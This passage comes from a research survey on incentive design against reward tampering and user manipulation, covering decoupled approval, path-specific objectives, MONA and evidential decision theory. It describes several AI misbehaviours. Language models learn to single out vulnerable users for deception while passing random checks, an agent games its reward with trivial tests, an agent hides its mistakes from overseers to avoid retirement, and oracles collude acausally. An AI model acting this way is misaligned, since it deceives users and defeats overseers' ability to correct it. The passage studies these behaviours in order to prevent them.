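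*Direct learning* removes the link from feedback to reward. The reward depends on what people intend, which the agent can't affect, and their feedback is only evidence of that intent. This is the commenter's remedy for the cake example. An agent with an accurate model learns nothing from an answer that it dictated, so it has no reason to dictate one. But it still has a reason to make feedback more informative, so it might interrogate people forcefully.

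The agent also needs a model of how feedback depends on people's intentions. It never observes those intentions, so it can't learn this relationship from data and the designers have to specify it. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports randomised experiments that address the mismatch by changing the feedback instead of the model, teaching people to state their preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes.

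The *counterfactual reward* design prevents the agent's actual actions from influencing the reward function used to evaluate them. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which the agent acts and one in which it follows the default policy. If people respond in the same way in both worlds, the agent can learn from experience how they give feedback, so the designers don't have to specify a model of people's intentions. The agent still has an incentive to find out what people would have said under the default policy, which could again lead it to interrogate them.

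### Approval for an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cuts a different link, the one from an action to the feedback on that same action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks a supervisor for approval of the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. The supervisor's approval is supposed to account for long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't plan for approval at later steps.

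Suppose that working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent sees. If the agent always receives feedback on the action it performs, working scores 1 and tampering 10. Now let it draw the two actions separately, choosing each option half the time. It tampers in half the cases whatever it asks about, so the average scores are:

asks about working: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

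asks about tampering: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The bonus raises both scores equally, and the learning algorithm responds only to the difference between them, so the agent learns to work. Independent sampling serves the same purpose as the coin toss that set the barometer's needle, because it removes the correlation between the action under evaluation and the false score.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation in which agents collect apples. Movable blocks store the feedback, so an agent can change its score by pushing them.

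| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% or 26% | 13.4 or 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12% | 13.7 or 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Where there are two figures, they come from two learning algorithms. The penalised agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. Much of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time, even without decoupling, but agents trained that way without decoupling still tampered when they happened to pass a block. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows what the method does with accurate feedback. People may not be able to give accurate feedback about actions they never see.

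The proof also assumes that tampering changes the score of every query equally, but persuasion often affects some queries more than others. An agent might convince its supervisor that tampering is good, which would add 10 only to the scores of queries about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, those queries score 10p on average, while queries about working still score 1. Tampering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still help if such actions are rare enough at the start, and in this example it does if p starts below 0.1.

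### Feedback that the agent ignores

An agent that follows what people would have said under a default policy may disregard what they actually say. Suppose a cleaning robot's default policy is to stand idle, but it vacuums at night and its owner tells it to stop. The owner would not have complained if the robot had stood idle, so the complaint need not change the reward the robot pursues. Taylor raised the same objection to Armstrong's shutdown proposal.

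Choosing a more active default policy gives people more to react to, but it also lets the policy influence them. Designers have to settle such choices early, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues concede. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever change the learning process. If the process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that keeps the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

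A more basic difficulty is that people's preferences change anyway. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for an agent that can affect those preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, so each later one is worth 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

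Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, unless he is already a believer. Then the system keeps him one, and if he recovers, it has a reason to convert him again. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. The system has no reason to make Derek dislike poetry, but he comes to dislike it as a side effect.

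Carroll and colleagues also propose acting only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing passes this test. They found that each of the eight objectives either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Several also depend on a definition of doing nothing, which may be hard to supply when, for example, the agent runs a news feed and has to show something.

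### Language models and their users

Developers have become interested in training language models on ratings from the people who use them, such as a thumbs up. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models this way with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. If a model manipulated all of that 2% and nobody else, a check of 50 random conversations would find no manipulation about 36% of the time. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this would work on real people, but the incentive is the same as in the cake example, since the model is rewarded for what the user says after it has had a chance to influence the answer.

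*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) points out that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback. It shows that users can influence a model too, since a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make one spread false information. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes.

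*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative methods and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Such tests can reveal a manipulative model before release, but they don't remove the incentive to manipulate that training on ratings creates. Decoupled approval would remove that incentive only if users could fairly judge replies they had not received, and if the replies they did receive had not already made them favour similar ones.

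## Objectives that ignore effects through a protected part of the world

Several remedies for problems in reward learning cut the causal path from an agent's actions to the feedback or preferences that define its reward. The same idea extends to any part of the world that designers want to protect. The agent pursues an ordinary goal, but its objective excludes any effect its actions have on that goal through the protected part.

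### Ignoring one channel

An early rule of this kind appears in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah. Let B be the channel to ignore, such as the position of a shutdown button, and let C be the outcome the agent cares about. The agent draws its actions at random from some distribution d. To check whether another distribution d′ would be better, it calculates as follows:

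1. Draw an action A from d and find the value of B that A leads to.
2. Draw a separate action A′ from d′.
3. Score the outcome C of A′, with B set by intervention to the value from step 1.

The distribution d is acceptable if no d′ scores higher than d. Switching to another action never changes B in this calculation, so the agent gains nothing from an action's effect on B.

Taylor illustrates the rule with four actions. Utility is the number of paperclips if the button stays up, and it rewards shutting down if the button is pressed. People press the button if the agent makes 10 paperclips.

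| Action | Real position of the button | Utility if up | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is acceptable. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays up, in which case the agent would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, in which case the agent would do better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. The button is then pressed half the time, and under the rule, shutting down and making 10 paperclips are each worth 5, destroying the button is worth 4.5, and pressing it is worth 2.5.

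The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its actual utility is always 0 because it makes paperclips only when people will press the button and shuts down only when they won't. Destroying the button would have given it a utility of 9. The game is extreme because people's reaction always makes the agent's choice worthless, but it shows how wrong the agent's estimates can be.

A commenter raised a different objection. Suppose a fair coin lands where the agent can see it, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. But the rule draws the button's position separately from the coin, so even after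 seeing heads the agent gives a press a probability of one half. It values a paperclip at 1 and a staple at 0.5, so it always makes paperclips and averages only 1.

Two participants disagreed about whether the agent should also ignore things that merely correlate with the channel. One thought it should, because the coin matters only through the button. The other wanted an agent that notices when people are about to shut it down and limits the damage, without trying to influence them. For a shutdown button, the second view seems right, because using the coin to predict the press doesn't manipulate anybody. But the rule can't allow this, because intervening on B cuts it off from all its causes, both the coin and the agent. Taylor reportedly knew of a version that reacts to such signs, but an agent that used it would not remain stable when it reflected on its own design.

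Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) suggests predicting B from a default distribution of actions fixed in advance. Taylor's objection, which also applies to Armstrong's later shutdown proposal, was that people may respond quite differently to the default than to what the agent really does, so the agent might not even look at the button. Armstrong then proposed updating the prediction on the agent's past actions and using the default only for the current one. Taylor worried that such an agent might rewrite itself to stop the updating.

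Three years later, another commenter found a flaw in Armstrong's formula that Taylor and Olah's rule doesn't have. The formula fixes the probability of each value of B but then conditions on that value instead of intervening, so in the example of the coin and the arm, the arm would again raise the value of the unpressed cases from 5 to 10.

### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the idea for agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z. A part is delicate if it is both *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example.

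A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, as with political beliefs, or the designers may not trust their own description of what they want. If Z is the mechanism that delivers the reward, an agent that changes it can also disable the penalty for changing it. The law may forbid certain rewards, such as one for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge must apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

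Leaving Z out of the reward does not by itself protect it, as in the case of the recommender system rewarded only for clicks. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could have a reason to make people less likely to override it, since this need not harm anyone. People's willingness to intervene is therefore another candidate for protection.

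The design also needs Z to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They also draw on computer security, where making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. Their method suits systems that are similarly safe from accidents but not from attack.

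### Return with the delicate state at its default

The method relies on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose the recording adds 5 marks to a student's test result by making revision easier, but takes away 8 because the student stops attending. The total effect is −3. The effect that ignores attendance is +5, the difference the recording would make if the student attended exactly as before.

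A *path-specific objective* makes the agent maximise an effect of this kind. The designers choose a default action, ā. For each possible action a, the agent works out how Z would develop after ā, and then calculates its return as though it took a while Z developed in that way:

ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z(a))]

path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The formal definition subtracts the expected return of the default action, but this subtraction doesn't affect the choice. It also assumes some policy for the agent's later actions, so that each decision can be analysed separately.

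Holtman gives a good example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A system recommends five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as a recommendation doesn't appeal. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes fascinated by pandas and will click on all the others. The expected numbers of clicks are:

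cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2

pandas, with opinions unchanged: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

An ordinary system recommends pandas, but a system with a path-specific objective compares 0.97 with 0.66 and recommends cats. The second system has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, because Z(ā) is the same whichever action it considers. In the causal influence diagram for this objective, no path leads from the action through Z to the utility.

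The agent still has to estimate Z(ā). Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways:

| Estimate | Value of Z used in the calculation | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What Z would become if the agent followed a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a separate rule predicts from the present state | The designers know how Z tends to change by itself |
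| Fixed state | The value of Z now or at the start | They can record Z and expect it to change little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled option and treat the other two as approximations of it. In all three cases, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the protected part of the world. The definition covers several earlier designs, including decoupled approval and the frozen model of a user's original preferences.

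### Why experiments cannot measure the objective

Suppose a news site can use a lively headline or a plain one, and the plain one is the default. In a randomised trial, half the users open the article under each headline. Opening it makes a user come back tomorrow but also changes the user's opinions. Tomorrow's post gets a click only from users who come back with their opinions unchanged.

To score the lively headline, the site needs to know which users would come back after seeing it but would have kept their opinions after seeing the plain one. Those are the users who would open the article under the lively headline but not under the plain one. There are no such users if the same people would open the article under either headline, but they make up half of all users if each headline attracts exactly the people who would ignore the other. Both possibilities fit the trial results perfectly,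 and a larger trial would not help, because nobody can see both headlines for the first time.

The difficulty is that opening the article affects tomorrow's click along two paths. The objective keeps the path through coming back and cuts the path through opinions, so computing it requires the same user's response to the lively headline for the first path and to the plain headline for the second. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect when the action influences a variable that affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut path. In problems that last more than one step, the next robust state is usually such a variable, since it affects later rewards both directly and by changing Z.

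A simulator can run the same user twice with the same random draws, once for each headline, and combine the results. This gives a definite answer only because the simulator's equations already specify which users would open which headline. Two simulators that both match the trial could give the lively headline values of 0 and 0.5, so the designers have to justify their choice of equations by something other than the trial. The fixed-state estimate requires weaker assumptions. It assumes only that opinions are held at their present value, which is an ordinary intervention, but nobody can hold a real person's opinions fixed to test the result.

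*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites a partial solution that Carroll and others proposed in 2022. Under fairly natural assumptions, a system can infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions, then estimate what the user would have clicked on if the system had not influenced those opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues had earlier suggested either assuming that posts don't affect one another or learning only from users who each saw a single post. Holtman replied that the assumption is false in practice and that one post per user would leave very little data. Recommender systems also usually pool the clicks of many similar users, which makes it hard to separate a user's original opinions from those the system has already influenced.

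### A person on the path and a drifting audience

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path would give 10, but a person is standing on the short path and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent uses the fixed-state estimate, so it calculates as though the person will stay on the path.

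The ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. Barging gains the path-specific agent nothing in its calculation, where the short path stays blocked, so it takes the long path. The researchers also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent had information about.

| Agent | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
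| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path because the person is no longer in the way. The researchers count this as an advantage, since the agent responds to changes in the delicate state but doesn't cause them on purpose. The behavior is also a little troubling, because the objective gives the agent no reason to take care around the person or help them out of the water. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty for barging would also have prevented the problem in this simple setting, but their method is meant for states like political opinion, where such a penalty is hard to write.

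The second simulation, which David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more active, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, which favours networks that have made their audience more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their activity as robust, reasoning that a system may fairly build loyalty through good service. They then calculated the scores used for copying as though preferences had followed the default.

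All three estimates slowed the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, activity changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences kept drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users become more interested in anything they see, and accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly show a user the same topic.

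Krueger's remedy was to move the networks between groups of users so that no network benefited from the audience it had shaped. In this simulation, the remedy slowed both learning and drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, which led to more drift. A path-specific objective can remove only the drift that comes from the incentive to shape the audience, and much of the drift here came from the networks' accuracy.

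### Influence without a motive

Stability matters because a system with no incentive to change a user's politics will still radicalise that user if the content they find most interesting happens to have that effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that one bad example can show that a system is unstable, but that proving stability is an open problem. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for isolated software, such as the code that computes a reward, and for political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption is less convincing for political preferences, since a recommender that reaches someone for hours a day may push harder than anything those preferences have withstood.

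Carey's thesis defines a second kind of incentive to cover such cases. There is an *impact incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the agent gains by moving it. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the agent's decision affects both the variable and the utility, even along separate paths. Cutting the path from opinions to clicks therefore doesn't rule out an impact incentive on opinions. Carroll and colleagues also include side effects in their definition of an incentive to influence people's preferences, and they describe including them as the more conservative choice.

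Designers could instead use an *impact measure*, which penalises the agent for any change in the delicate state from a baseline. This gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on that state, because it now has a reason to keep the state near the baseline. Carey thinks this is sometimes what people want. If political campaigners are using a platform to draw its users into extremism, an impact measure would lead the recommender to suppress their posts, whereas a path-specific objective would give it no reason to. But a path-specific objective lets users discover new interests, which an impact measure would discourage. An impact measure can also be easier to estimate. If it compares the overall distribution of opinions under two policies, rather than what each person would have thought under both, a randomised trial can supply the data.

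*Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits influence directly by capping both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step, relative to what would have happened under a baseline policy. These caps would restrain the accurate recommender whatever its objective, but someone must decide how much change is acceptable, a kind of judgement that a path-specific objective was meant to avoid.

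### The sword and the mace

In their post, Armstrong and Gorman make a stronger criticism, aimed at the recommender that Carey, Langlois and colleagues had redesigned to use its users' original opinions. They argue that an agent can shift a protected variable systematically, just as a manipulator would, if the variable is correlated with something the agent is still allowed to use.

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. A patented trick for raising sales is to match new players against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, so that the new players blame their defeat on the weapon and buy one. If the designers protect the player's ranking of the weapons, the system must predict what the player would buy if the ranking had stayed as it was, *everything else being equal*.

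In the easy case, the game has a plain longsword and an expensive, flashy sword that works no better. Losing to an opponent with the flashy sword changes the player's ranking, but the player learns the same thing about sword fighting from either opponent. Once the system restores the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

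In another version of the example, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is still no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so a player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one. The illustrative prices are $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Equal | $5 |
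| Mace | Mace skills | Mace is better | $20 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Equal (hypothetical) | Never observed |

The system needs the last row but has data only on the first two. Those data fit a model in which players buy the weapon they rank highest. The answer is then $5, and the protection works. The data also fit a model in which players buy the weapon they have learned to use. The answer is then $20, and the system matches every new player against a mace, just as it would without the protection, because the player's skills stand in for the protected ranking.

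More varied data might contain the missing case, but probably only for unusual people. Suppose that 10 players in 10,000 lose to the mace without their ranking changing, and that 9 of those 10 are artists who buy the mace because it looks good. A system that relies on these records will predict an average of 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $5 = $18.50 and use the mace on everybody. It is conditioning on the ranking happening to stay the same, but the design called for an intervention. The designers wanted to know what ordinary players would do if something restored their ranking.

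A perfect causal model would prevent that mistake but might not protect the players. If learning to use a mace does cause people to buy one, the correct prediction is $20. Choosing the mace then serves the system's objective, and every player's ranking shifts as a side effect.

In reply, Everitt's group accepted the main point, that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it, especially if the variable is correlated with utility. They therefore renamed the concept an "instrumental" control incentive. Armstrong answered that calling the influence a side effect understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

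Holtman found the example oddly constructed. It omits a direct effect of the match on purchases, since a player who loses everything to a strong opponent has to buy replacements. It also leaves unclear whether the harm lies in the changed ranking or in trying to maximise sales at all. If maximising sales is the problem, the correlation is irrelevant.

Holtman's remedy is to protect the player's skills as well as the ranking, so that the system must predict purchases with both unchanged. Designers could separate out and protect further variables in the same way, though he remarks that choosing opponents at random would be less trouble in practice. The remedy works for the example, but much of the criticism still holds, because designers must find every variable that could stand in for the protected one, and each one they protect makes the system worse at its job. Holtman also prefers to say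 that these methods "suppress" an incentive rather than "remove" it.

Armstrong and Gorman note that Armstrong's original version of utility indifference avoids the difficulty. It takes its counterfactual over a random future event, which, unlike a person's opinions, is independent of everything the agent can affect now.

### Short-sighted agents and divided ones

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) cut more causal paths without needing a counterfactual. They train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent may have one on all of them. The designers don't have to decide which parts of the future are delicate, and the agent can't benefit from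 a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by persuading a human overseer that an action will turn out well. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time because they thought those systems posed limited risks.

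Another criticism is that the graphical test these designs rely on can miss an incentive when it is applied to the parts of a system separately. Many learning systems have two parts, a *critic* that predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* that picks the action with the highest prediction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that the test finds no incentive for either part to manipulate the state of the world. The system as a whole intuitively has one, since its actions change the state and the state determines the reward. The paper proves that the two parts can be described together as one agent whose utility is the reward, and a diagram of that single agent shows the incentive.

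Carey's thesis makes the same point with an example from Paul Christiano. The agent's influence on the next state counts as a side effect if the agent is defined as the function that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, but as a means to its goal if the agent is defined as the whole learning system. The physical system and its effects are the same under both definitions, so a designer could remove an incentive from the diagram by redefining the agent, without making anyone safer.

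## Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

An evidential agent treats its actions as evidence about anything that correlates with them, including what its overseers have decided, what its copies are doing and what people have predicted about it. As in Newcomb's problem, this can give it incentives that a causal influence diagram doesn't show.

### A kitten and a retirement decision

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An infected agent pets a kitten 80% of the time and a healthy one 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and infection −10. An evidential agent calculates

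pet the kitten: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

leave it alone: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and leaves the kitten alone, although this cures nobody. A causal agent keeps the probability of infection at 0.5 for both actions. It values petting at −4 and leaving the kitten alone at −5, so it pets the kitten.

The same numbers apply to a more worrying case. Suppose overseers have already decided to retire one of two versions of a software agent, and the agent doesn't know which version it is. Retirement has a value of -10 to the agent. The version they will retire reports its own mistakes 80% of the time, and the other version 20% of the time. Reporting a mistake has a value of 1, because someone then helps to fix it. An evidential agent keeps quiet, because silence is evidence that it is the version the overseers will keep. It hides information from them because of a decision it cannot change. The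 diagram has no arrow from the report to the decision, so the graphical test detects no incentive.

Everitt and colleagues argue that such correlations are fairly common, since employers, spouses and parents all try to predict how others will behave. Someone with an AI system's source code could predict its behavior much better. When the stakes are high, even a slightly accurate prediction can change an evidential agent's choice. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

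### Two oracles that reason alike

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when a random event erases its answer before anyone can read it, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. Armstrong, one of its designers, later pointed out that its answer could still increase another oracle's reward, and that two oracles might do this for each other.

For some illustrative numbers, suppose that each oracle has its own 1% chance of erasure, that the two can't communicate, and that the full reward is 1. An honest forecast earns 0.80 on average. Either oracle could instead add a message that leads its readers to give the other oracle the full reward. The message works half the time when people read it, and it lowers the accuracy score of the oracle that adds it to 0.79. When one oracle's answer is erased, people read the other's answer 99% of the time, so a message from the other oracle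 succeeds with probability 0.495. An honest oracle then expects 0.495 × 1 + 0.505 × 0.80 ≈ 0.90. The full set of expected rewards, given that an oracle's own answer is erased, is:

| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle adds a message |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Add a message | 0.79 | 0.89 |

An oracle gets slightly more reward by answering honestly, whatever the other oracle does, so a causal decision theorist answers honestly. An evidential oracle that expects the other to reason exactly as it does expects 0.89 from adding the message and 0.80 from answering honestly, so it adds the message. With these numbers, adding the message is better for an evidential oracle whenever the two are more than about 54% likely to make the same choice. Researchers call such a bargain *acausal*, because neither oracle's choice causes the other's. The erasure works as intended,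 and no causal path leads from an oracle's answer to its own reward.

An oracle that intervenes on its choice might accept the bargain too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a rule that intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, whereas causal decision theory intervenes on the physical act. If both oracles run the same function, this intervention changes both answers at once, and the oracle again compares 0.89 with 0.80. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the similar idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as entirely under its "logical control". Specifying do() is therefore not enough, because designers also have to know which variable the agent takes itself to be setting. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the main decision theories using causal graphs that also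 represent the rule behind each decision.

Armstrong's argument is only about incentives. He noted that oracles that reason this way won't necessarily attempt the bargain, because that depends on their exact decision theory and on the rest of the design, including its security.

An obvious countermeasure is to use a single random draw that erases all the answers together. Nobody then reads a message in the cases that count, so honesty earns 0.80 against 0.79. But the oracle must be sure that no other oracle has a separate erasure event. If it isn't, it could add a message to benefit any oracle that would do the same. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's argument worried that this makes ignorant oracles more dangerous than well-informed ones, so the problem could appear early in development. Another replied that the message works only if it takes effect before the episode ends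 and the other oracle's answer goes unread, which is unlikely at first. Armstrong had also devised a general method for blocking acausal trade, but didn't expect it to work here because whoever delivers the rewards could probably see what both oracles had done.

A more ambitious proposal is for each oracle to assume that its algorithm outputs nothing, wherever that algorithm or an equivalent one is running. Its model of the world then contains no partner to bargain with. This would also help with oracles that don't bargain but whose forecasts confirm each other. The proposer compared it to running a simulation of the world and changing the result to 7 whenever anything in it computes the millionth digit of pi. The idea is intuitive, but nobody in the discussion could formally define what counts as the same computation.

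### Conditioning on one action or on a whole policy

Agents usually act more than once, so an evidential agent must decide how much of its own future behaviour to count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions, one that conditions only on the agent's next action and one that conditions on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. They prove that this distinction makes no difference to a causal agent, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about anything earlier.

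The two evidential versions disagree in a longer form of the kitten problem. The agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any risk from the parasite. If it doesn't, it will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20% of the time if it is infected. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, and after doing so they would give infection a probability of 1/21, which is worth −0.48. Their values for skipping the doctor are

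next action only: 0.40 × (−10) + 0.60 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.3

whole policy: 0.32 × (−10) + 0.68 × (−0.48) ≈ −3.5

where the first term covers falling ill without meeting a kitten. The agent that conditions on its next action pays the doctor. The other agent already counts the fact that it *wouldn't* pet a kitten as evidence of good health, so it skips a treatment worth having because of a choice it may never face. A causal agent would pet the kitten if it met one, values skipping the doctor at −4.4, and pays.

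Everitt and colleagues also extend Newcomb's problem in two ways, using a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

| Problem | Evidential agent (either version) | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes | Refuses, then takes one box | Signs, then takes one box |
| The agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing | Doesn't look, then takes one box | Doesn't mind, then takes both |

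The causal agent signs the contract because signing will change the prediction, so it values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. The evidential agent avoids looking because it would take both boxes once it knew what was inside. Both reactions could matter for oversight, since a causal agent that expects people to predict its behaviour has a reason to bind or modify itself beforehand, and an evidential agent can have a reason to avoid freely available information.

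The causal agent's behaviour also depends on which uncertainties the modeller attributes to a hidden state that influences the agent's actions and which to chance in the environment. If the modeller attributes them all to chance, the causal agent behaves exactly like the agent that conditions on its next action. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to make this choice in general.

### What reinforcement learning converges to

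Designers who train an agent don't pick its decision theory directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what training produces when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that chose each morning at random between careful and aggressive driving would probably do better on the careful days, because other drivers couldn't tell which kind of day it was. But if a whole fleet drives carefully and other drivers know it, they cut the cars off. The random trial correctly measures the effect of driving carefully today, but not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

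Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the probability p with which the agent takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

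both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so it moves towards always taking both and ends up earning 5.

The general theorem uses a condition from philosophy. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one, given that the agent is following that policy. If a value-based learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, its policy can only converge to a ratifiable one. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring too soon can settle on taking one box instead, because it no longer compares the two actions.

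This looks like causal decision theory, but the learner gets there by conditioning, since it averages the rewards that followed each action. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it agree here because a random draw picks the action once the policy is fixed, and the predictor can't see the draw. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor could foresee the action itself with fixed accuracy, this would become an ordinary learning problem. The same learner would then find that taking only one box earns more reward. Whether the trained agent looks causal therefore depends on what the predictor knows.

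Whether a trained agent treats its own choices as evidence also depends on what the training assigns values to. Earlier researchers showed that learners that value whole policies, rather than single actions, converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Oesterheld (2019) points out that when a human overseer scores an agent by the expected value of its actions, both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's own influence the agent's behaviour.

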